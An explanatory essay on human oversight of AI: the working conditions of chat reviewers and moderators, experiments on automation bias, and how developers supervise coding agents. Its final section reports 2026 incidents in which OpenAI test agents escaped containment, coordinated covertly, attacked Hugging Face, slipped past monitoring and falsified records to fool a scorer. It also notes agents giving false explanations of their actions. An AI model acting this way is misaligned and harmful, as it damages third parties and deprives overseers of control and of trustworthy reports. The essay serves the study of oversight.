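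Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people also read chats to improve Claude, but only those of users who have switched on the "Help improve our AI models" setting. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* states that the company separates the chat from the user's ID before review and gives access to a small number of staff involved in training. The company may still use chats flagged by its safety software to enforce its rules and improve its safety models. Google tells Gemini users that people may review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors working to personalise its AI may see certain personal information.

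### Low pay and disturbing material in Nairobi

One Project Lily rater in North America earns more than $50 an hour, well above the usual pay for similar moderation work, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. The rater called the work repetitive and complained that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other.

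OpenAI's earlier labellers in Kenya had far worse conditions. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* investigated the outsourcing firm Sama, whose staff took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling disturbing text to help make ChatGPT less toxic. TIME reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers. One said he had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality in front of a child.

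OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, according to LADbible. Sama said it offered counselling, and it ended the work early in 2022. A person who corrects ChatGPT's emojis now earns at least 25 times what these workers took home for reading about abuse, though the two wages come from different countries and years and aren't directly comparable.

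Sama also moderated Facebook posts from across Africa between 2019 and 2023. Its former moderators describe watching videos of child abuse and killings for hours without enough access to counsellors. According to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), Sama has replied that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, and Meta has replied that it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained support on site.

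*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT began to organise together. More than 150 of them voted to form a union in May 2023. In Nairobi in April 2025, the international federation UNI Global Union launched an alliance of moderators' unions to put pressure on the technology companies as well as their contractors.

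### The court cases in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued in May 2022. He alleges poor conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. A larger group of moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama dismissed them. They claim that Majorel, which took over Facebook's moderation, then refused to consider them for the same jobs. Reports put the group at between 184 and 187 people, and the Associated Press reports that they want $1.6 billion in compensation.

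Meta argued that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the cases because it had no operations in the country and didn't employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, but also refused to make the companies pay the moderators' salaries while the case continued. The ruling came more than two years after Motaung sued.

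The labour court has decided little since. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that it postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026. In April it ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica presented this as a victory for the moderators, but the order was only procedural. The case returned to court on 19 October. According to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026), the allegations include forced labour, human trafficking and deliberate harm to mental health, and none has yet been established. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports another suit against Meta and Sama.

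Kenya's politicians may decide who is responsible before the judges do. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) reports that parliament approved amendments in August that make contractors answer workers' claims even if another company benefits from the work. This would in effect free Meta and other clients from liability. A client could then set a punishing pace, and a worker who fell ill could claim only from the contractor, which may not have the money to pay.

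Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in December 2024 that nobody would be able to take them to court again, but sixteen months later Sama announced 1,108 layoffs because Meta had ended another contract. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing in November 2026.

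### How the work harms people, and what helps

Booth's *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD* (The Guardian, 2024) reports medical evidence from the Kenyan lawsuit. A senior psychiatrist at a Nairobi hospital assessed 144 of the former moderators and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which he rated severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases.

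The people he assessed were volunteers with a claim for compensation, so they may have been the worst affected. Even if every petitioner he didn't assess were healthy, about 78% of the 185 petitioners would have PTSD. But people who felt well had less reason to join the lawsuit, and there was no comparison group of Nairobi workers with similar pay and insecurity. The diagnoses are good evidence that many former moderators are seriously ill, but they can't establish what share of moderators the job harms.

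A survey that didn't depend on a lawsuit found less illness, but more than a quarter of moderators still had moderate to severe psychological distress. Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-Being* (2024). Those who saw distressing material more often had more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma. The relationship was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. Because the survey took place at one point in time, distressed moderators may have just remembered more of the bad material, and those who suffered most may already have quit.

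Daily limits are sensible given the link between exposure and distress, but they may only spread the same harm over more people. If distress rises in proportion to the number of videos a person watches, dividing 1,000 videos among twice as many people halves the harm to each and leaves the total unchanged. The total falls only if later videos in a day do more damage than the first ones. Rotating moderators to easier work may also just redistribute the harm, and it takes specialists away from subjects they understand. Limiting exposure may still be worthwhile, because mild distress in 20 people is often easier to treat than severe illness in ten.

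Researchers have tested changes to how images are displayed more directly. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried greyscale and blurred images in live review work at Google. Greyscale improved reviewers' scores on a standard mood questionnaire, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease let online workers uncover parts of a blurred image, which reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies measured mood over a short period, and neither shows that greyscale or blurred images prevent PTSD.

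These tools are little help to people who read chats. The Sama worker's visions came from text, and a reviewer can't judge a written threat while it is blurred. Software could summarise the worst passages so that the reviewer opens them only if necessary, but the reviewer's view of the case would then depend partly on the software whose flag they are supposed to check.

There is less evidence for counselling. Experience in Nairobi suggests that it should continue after the job ends. A petitioner told allAfrica that the former moderators were receiving no mental health care and that most were getting worse. Sama may provide unlimited support to its employees, as it claims, but that would not help people who no longer work there.

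Facebook accepted some of these measures in 2020, when it settled a lawsuit by American moderators. It promised more counselling, and tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. It also agreed to pay $52 million, or about $4,600 before legal fees for each of the roughly 11,250 people eligible.

### What a standing team needs

A moderation team needs readers who know the place as well as the language. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel movement. Commenters called him a "snake". Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him. Gathimba recounts the killing because Meareg's son is suing Meta over its algorithms. A reviewer reading a translation would also need to know that, during the war there, naming a man's ethnicity could put his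 life in danger.

Companies have sometimes assigned very few moderators to smaller languages. In its first transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, in 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators, all of whom worked in English. It had 81 for German, 52 for French, and one each for Dutch and Polish, which is too few to cover either language around the clock or when that person is away.

Round-the-clock staffing for a small language is inefficient, though. If a language produced 0.1% of the flags in the earlier example, reading them would take about 20 hours a week, but keeping one reader on duty at all hours takes about six people. A company could reasonably use machine translation for the first review and keep a fluent reader on call, as hospitals do with specialists. It could also share clinicians across languages to advise on cases where fantasy, illness and intent are hard to tell apart.

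Reviewers also need support staff. The table adds these staff to the earlier estimate of 670 reviewers for ChatGPT, using invented but plausible ratios.

| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged chats | Ten minutes each | 670 |
| Checking quality | A second person rereads 5% | 34 |
| Training | Half the readers leave each year, and each replacement trains for six weeks | 39 |
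| Leading teams | One leader for 15 readers | 45 |
| Counselling | One counsellor for 50 readers | 13 |
| Total | | 801 |

At Project Lily's rate of $50 an hour, 801 full-time people would cost about $83 million a year in wages. That is about 7 cents for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users on which the estimate of 670 reviewers is based. Offices, taxes, lawyers and psychiatrists might double the cost. High turnover is a separate problem, because a team that replaces half its readers every year has few people who remember last year's difficult cases.

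Reviewers who read about strangers' marriages and illnesses must keep what they read confidential, but a company can write the rules so broadly that they also hide its own failures. TIME's four interviewees spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods, and Motaung says he lost his job for organising. A better contract would forbid reviewers to reveal users' private details, but let them talk to their own doctor or lawyer and report a dangerous decision to a regulator. It should protect them even if they turn out to be wrong, because otherwise a reviewer who is 60% sure that managers have dismissed a real threat has good reason to keep quiet.

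### Employees or contractors?

Contractors have advantages. An outsourcing firm can recruit speakers of a language within weeks and move them to another client when demand falls. In 2023, Meta's moderators worked at more than 20 sites and handled over two million posts a day. Having sites in different time zones reduces the need for night shifts. Firms that specialise in moderation could also become better at training and counselling than a technology company for which moderation is a sideline.

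Clients have used contractors to distance themselves from responsibility. OpenAI left mental health care to Sama, and Meta told the Kenyan courts it wasn't the employer. Changing contractors also breaks up experienced teams, as it did when Facebook's moderation moved from Sama to Majorel. Each additional firm is another place where data can leak. Meta stopped working with Mercor, which handles payment for Project Lily's raters, after a data breach in April 2026, although the breach had no connection with OpenAI's project.

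The strongest reason to employ oversight reviewers directly is that it gives them more authority. An employee can more easily find the engineer who can switch a feature off, or question a manager who has closed a case. A contractor who does either may put the whole contract at risk. But direct employment doesn't guarantee this authority. Some OpenAI safety staff reportedly wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker but were overruled, and Meta insiders describe internal teams that have shrunk or disappeared.

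It would therefore make sense for companies to directly employ the people who decide on bans, escalations and police referrals, and to use contractors for rating and for sudden increases in work. Companies should share legal responsibility for their contractors' working conditions. If Meta had to pay part of the cost of a moderator's PTSD, it would have a financial reason to limit how many hours of violent content that moderator watches.

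### Automating the worst of the work

If reading and watching this material makes people ill, handing it to software is an attractive solution. This works best on material that software can recognise with near certainty, such as copies of a known abuse video, which people then don't need to watch again.

Other kinds of automation can make the job worse. Suppose each moderator sees 200 posts a day, of which 20 are disturbing. If software takes over 150 of the harmless ones, each moderator has 50 posts left, including the 20 disturbing ones. The company can then give one moderator the remaining posts of four and dismiss the other three. That person still sees 200 posts a day, but 80 of them are disturbing, as many as all four moderators used to see between them. Meta's fall in moderator numbers therefore doesn't by itself show that the remaining moderators are better off.

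The software also has to learn from examples that people have labelled, which is why Sama's staff read descriptions of abuse. One labelled example can spare thousands of later viewers from seeing similar material, so the work may do much more good than harm overall, but the labellers deserve the same counselling and exposure limits as moderators.

People will still have to review the cases that software classifies with low confidence, and some that it classifies with high confidence, to check for errors. A company can protect these reviewers by tracking how many disturbing items each person sees, as well as how many items they review per hour, and by hiring more people when exposure to disturbing items rises. This hiring would make the savings from automation smaller than they appear when managers count only the jobs removed.

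## Experiments and field studies on whether people catch AI errors

The strain on reviewers is easier to justify if they catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people work with AI systems. On average, the results are discouraging for human oversight, but they vary greatly with the task and the person's knowledge.

### People and AI together, against the better of the two

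*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It compared the pair with whichever of the two did better alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 80%, and the doctor using the AI 76%. The AI has helped the doctor, but it would have diagnosed more cases correctly by itself.

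On average, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. But the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. On a test where scores typically spread 10 points around the average, a difference of 0.23 is 2.3 points.

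Pairs lost most clearly on decision tasks (g = −0.27), where people choose from a fixed set of options, as a moderator does when deciding whether to remove a post. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they gained (g = 0.19), but this figure comes from only 34 of the 370 results and the true gain could be zero.

Who was better alone mattered even more. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team of researchers that found both patterns with the same experimental design. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well can also tell which of the AI's suggestions to reject.

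If that is right, overseers are most useful where they know something the AI doesn't, and such cases will become rarer as models improve. But it is a high bar to expect a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the most demanding of three ways oversight can work. In the other two, a person catches individual errors or takes over when a system reaches its limits.

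Average accuracy also treats all errors as equal. An overseer who stops two fatal mistakes in 1,000 cases and introduces 20 trivial ones makes the overall accuracy lower than the software's alone, but most people would want to keep that overseer.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate current models, and most of them used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to hope that people would work better with newer systems.

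*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI, drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes months to appear, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

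A person and an AI working together sometimes outperform either one alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either the students or the model alone.

The design of the experiments may also make people look worse than they could be. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI pair tended to do slightly better than the better partner alone (0.12), and without feedback slightly worse (−0.17), though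 neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

Many moderators probably work in conditions closer to those without feedback. A reviewer who dismisses a worrying ChatGPT conversation may never learn whether the user later hurt someone.

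### Why people miss errors

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can develop in sensible people. If a system is right 95 times out of 100, checking it is wasted effort 95 times, so people gradually check less and accept the wrong answers along with the right ones. They may also overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The EU's AI Act mentions this bias by name.

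*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got unaltered suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were subtle but a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

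Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. It was probably wider on the flawed cases, since both groups had unaltered advice on the other three cases. If the whole gap came from the flawed half, the loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which was optional. The course clearly didn't make the doctors immune to flawed advice, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

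Experience gives people some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

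Doctors did better in the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, where general cardiologists overseeing a language model usually spotted its hallucinations (details it had made up), and the combination made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, but that figure may leave out hallucinations that none of them noticed.

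How easily a person can check an answer may explain part of the difference between these trials. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its answers become harder to verify. A cardiologist can check the scan report for a feature from the model's answer, but a moderator can't look up whether a stranger's threat is sincere.

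Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare, even without AI. In what psychologists call the prevalence effect, people who examine mostly harmless items come to expect harmless items and need stronger evidence before they object.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment, first published in 2021, in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. One group worked through 12 blocks of 80 images in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. Although the researchers told the students this proportion in advance, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Miss rates were lower when cancerous cells were more common.

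The students were beginners judging cells, so the 51.1% figure doesn't apply to professional moderators. The direction of the effect is still worrying for moderation, where real threats can be much rarer than one in ten. In the earlier calculation for ChatGPT, fewer than one flag in 100 was real.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three people each recognise a threat 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote recognises about 90% of threats. But if each recognises only 49%, as the students did, the majority recognises about 48%. When Epping and colleagues pooled the students' answers, larger groups likewise missed more threats. A company could escalate a case whenever any one of the three reviewers objects. That would catch up to 87% of threats, though fewer if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones, and would also escalate many more harmless cases.

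Epping and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images. The researchers mixed in practice images with known answers, told people how they had done on them, and varied the share that were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images when half the practice images were cancerous than when only 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. A moderation company could likewise give reviewers regular practice cases that contain real threats.

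Time pressure should make both problems worse, because accepting a suggestion takes a second and checking it may take ten minutes. If a reviewer has three minutes per case and needs six to read a user's earlier conversations, they will miss any threat visible only in those conversations, however careful they are. The Pakistani trial's registration lists time constraints as likely to worsen automation bias, but the trial didn't test this. Both groups had 75 minutes for six cases, or about 12 minutes per case, so the gap between them can't be due to the time allowed.

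More time helps only if reviewers use it, and those who already trust the software may stop reading early. A company could test whether more time helps by randomly giving reviewers either three or ten minutes for each test case and comparing how many errors they catch.

### How developers supervise software agents

Agents add to the work of oversight because the user has to judge the system's actions along the way as well as its final answer. Software developers were among the first to do this every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the sample is mostly experienced people at one well-resourced company.

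The developers did much of their checking before the agent started. Some wrote lists of things it must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke the task into small pieces. Afterwards they read the changes to the code, ran tests, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could judge the result instead. The reasoning wasn't always reliable. One developer estimated that the agent gave the wrong explanation for its actions about 10% of the time, and it always sounded confident. Others found that correcting an agent partway through a task didn't work well, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

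Reading the finished code was tiring too, because there was a lot of it and developers found it harder to follow than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Many therefore relied on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, or assuming that the code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, which the agent had sometimes written itself.

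The developers checked more of the agent's code when more could go wrong. One approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention. But developers also trusted the agent most on unfamiliar subjects, which was riskier because they were least able to notice mistakes there. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

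One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but an experiment in *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) suggests some caution. Yorke had eight configurations of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sort about 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic. Even when all eight chose the same topic, human coders had chosen a different one about 21% of the time. Two agents built on different models may share fewer mistakes, but their agreement is still weaker evidence of a correct answer than it feels.

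When interviewed, the developers were giving agents small tasks. If an agent works alone for 12 hours, a developer who checks the work only at the end has much more to read, and any damage along the way has already happened.

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. As with reviewers, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a user is careless. For example, two users could each receive 100 requests, two of them dangerous, and approve 98. One might refuse the two dangerous requests, while the other refuses two harmless ones that look strange and approves the dangerous ones.

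A high approval rate may also mean that the user took precautions earlier. If a list of forbidden actions already blocks the worst commands, most of the remaining requests should be approved. In a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do little harm, reading every request closely would waste time. To tell good judgment from habit, a company would have to know which requests were dangerous. For example, it could insert a few harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many the user refuses.

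### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Part of his argument, in Yorke's summary, is that such rules often rely on assumptions about reviewers' abilities, and that these assumptions need evidence.

A weak oversight rule could be worse than none. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that wrongly accuses many claimants of fraud. Without a rule, the office would have to defend the software's accuracy, and might reject it. An oversight rule makes the software easier to buy, because the office can reply that a caseworker checks every accusation. If the caseworkers approve almost everything, claimants are no better protected. The office can also blame the caseworker when an accusation turns out to be false.

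This argument holds only if people miss many of the errors and the rule makes officials more willing to adopt bad software. The experiments partly support the first condition, although the cardiologists did well. Experiments on reviewers can't establish the second, which would require comparing what agencies bought with and without such rules.

Kasneci and Kasneci make a related argument about oversight that exists only in form, but they focus more on what happens inside an organisation after it appoints a reviewer. They argue that, under pressure, people and software adapt to each other until the reviewer merely confirms the software's output. A signature in the file is then poor evidence that anyone could have stopped a harmful decision.

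Kasneci and Kasneci argue that human oversight can be designed and tested like any other safety measure, so organisations need not give up on it. They want organisations to set a minimum time for reviewing critical decisions, name a person who answers for the whole system, and decide in advance which failures would make them withdraw it. This largely answers Green, provided that organisations act on bad results. If reviewers miss most of the errors in a test and the organisation keeps the software anyway, the test only gives it something else to cite in its defence.

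### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose a company plants 50 errors among 1,000 items, and its reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%. With only 50 planted errors, some of this is luck, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The result still shows that the reviewers catch many errors of this kind under these conditions. But they missed 20, so the company would be wrong to assume that human review stops nearly all of them.

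The detection rate doesn't show whether the reviewers can tell errors from correct items. The table compares two invented teams that both catch 30 of the 50 errors. For simplicity, the other 950 items are all correct.

| | Careful team | Team that objects to 60% of items at random |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct items wrongly flagged | 19 of 950 | 570 of 950 |
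| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 5% |

In practice, some of the 950 will contain real errors. If the reviewers find 12, the number they missed depends on how easy real errors are to spot. If they are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 and the reviewers missed eight. If they are only half as easy, there were about 40 and the reviewers missed 28. The company can't tell from this test which is true, because the planted errors may not resemble the real ones.

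Planting errors also makes errors more common. If real errors occur in five items out of 1,000, adding 50 makes them 11 times as frequent. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may do better during the test than in ordinary weeks. They may also try harder if they know they are being tested. A company could reduce both problems by planting a few errors every week without announcing them. If it tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, they can also learn from the test.

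The company can't tell from a 60% rate why reviewers missed the other errors, either. They may have had too little time or no access to the earlier conversations, and each cause needs a different remedy. The company should also look at which 20 errors got through, because one credible threat matters more than twenty misspelt names.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking the quality of reviewers' overrides. For example, a reviewer who overrules the software 40 times and is right 30 times has corrected 30 errors and introduced 10. A reviewer who overrules it 100 times and is right 50 times looks more independent but has introduced as many errors as they corrected.

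They also suggest tracking escalations, but the rate may fall either because the software has improved or because managers have made it clear that they don't want to hear about problems. To find out which, someone has to reread a sample of the cases that reviewers didn't escalate.

Reviewers can also achieve more if the right cases reach them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was, and a rule decided which answers should go to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would have missed this difference.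 The result covers one task, and most of the researchers work at Scale AI, an AI company with a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

The rule that selects cases for human review also needs testing. In Yorke's experiment, the rule was to send every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person. It would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the configuration, even though accuracy barely changed. The score was a probability taken from one point in the model's output, and in some configurations that point could come before the final answer. An agency that copied another office's threshold could therefore end up reviewing a very different share of its cases. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they expect human oversight but don't consistently require organisations to report how they choose the cases for review.

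Even software that selects cases for review well will miss some errors, so people should check some unflagged cases too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary review continued alongside. When it flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because the software could not detect some kinds of error. These results depend on assumed rates, including that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown.

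Checking a modest sample of unflagged cases works well for payment errors, which are common enough to appear in it, but not for threats as rare as those in the ChatGPT calculation.

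## How OpenAI and Anthropic detected and stopped their own agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In June, another OpenAI agent had got into a non-public part of an Australian government website. OpenAI intended neither incident. A software developer may supervise a few agents on small tasks, but an AI company runs thousands at once, so software has to do most of the monitoring. People then decide what an alert means, whether to stop the agents and whom to tell.

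### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

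Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so information about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from the company's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
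| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet, both against OpenAI's intentions | A team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | Explored the research network | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared software service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and let cyber tests resume |
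| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

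The alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, so slow reactions don't explain the failure to act on it. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company assumed the activity was part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

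That mistake would be understandable, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses. To see the danger, a responder had to know which systems were part of the test and that the agents weren't meant to communicate at all.

OpenAI's responders got stronger evidence on 5 July, when they found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. Another team had seen signs in late May that agents were working together, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't have that evidence and hadn't yet realised it was happening.

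Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. As with the Tumbler Ridge file, judging the response fairly also requires knowing how many similar but harmless alerts the responders saw that month.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer.

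Even the alert of 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the agents itself.

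The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers seems to have been limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests.

### Reading 70,000 messages

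OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

People could have read all 70,000 messages. At a minute each, that would have taken about 1,170 hours, or a week's work for 39 people reading 30 hours each. The agents' transcripts, which record their actions and reasoning, would have taken far longer. METR had about 1,300 of them, and most ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each contained only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or a year's work for 87 people.

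METR's investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data. Others tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so one summary didn't make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule this out.

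Still, a reader who knew that the agents weren't supposed to be able to talk to one another could tell from a single message that something was wrong. If 1,200 of 30,000 agents were using the board, a random sample of 50 agents would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Random checks are far more promising here than for ChatGPT, where staff might have to read the chats of ten million people to find one missed threat.

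Reviewers would still need software to find the right passage in a transcript of 1.5 million words. The software would have to look at sequences of actions, because a single step often looks innocent. For example, an agent's request for a missing file seems routine, but it becomes alarming if the agent should be alone, gets an answer, and then contacts a company unrelated to its task. A useful alert would show these steps on one page, next to a description of what the agent was allowed to do.

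Reviewers also need records they can trust. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. All the cases it found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says such attempts never affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR and OpenAI are describing different records.

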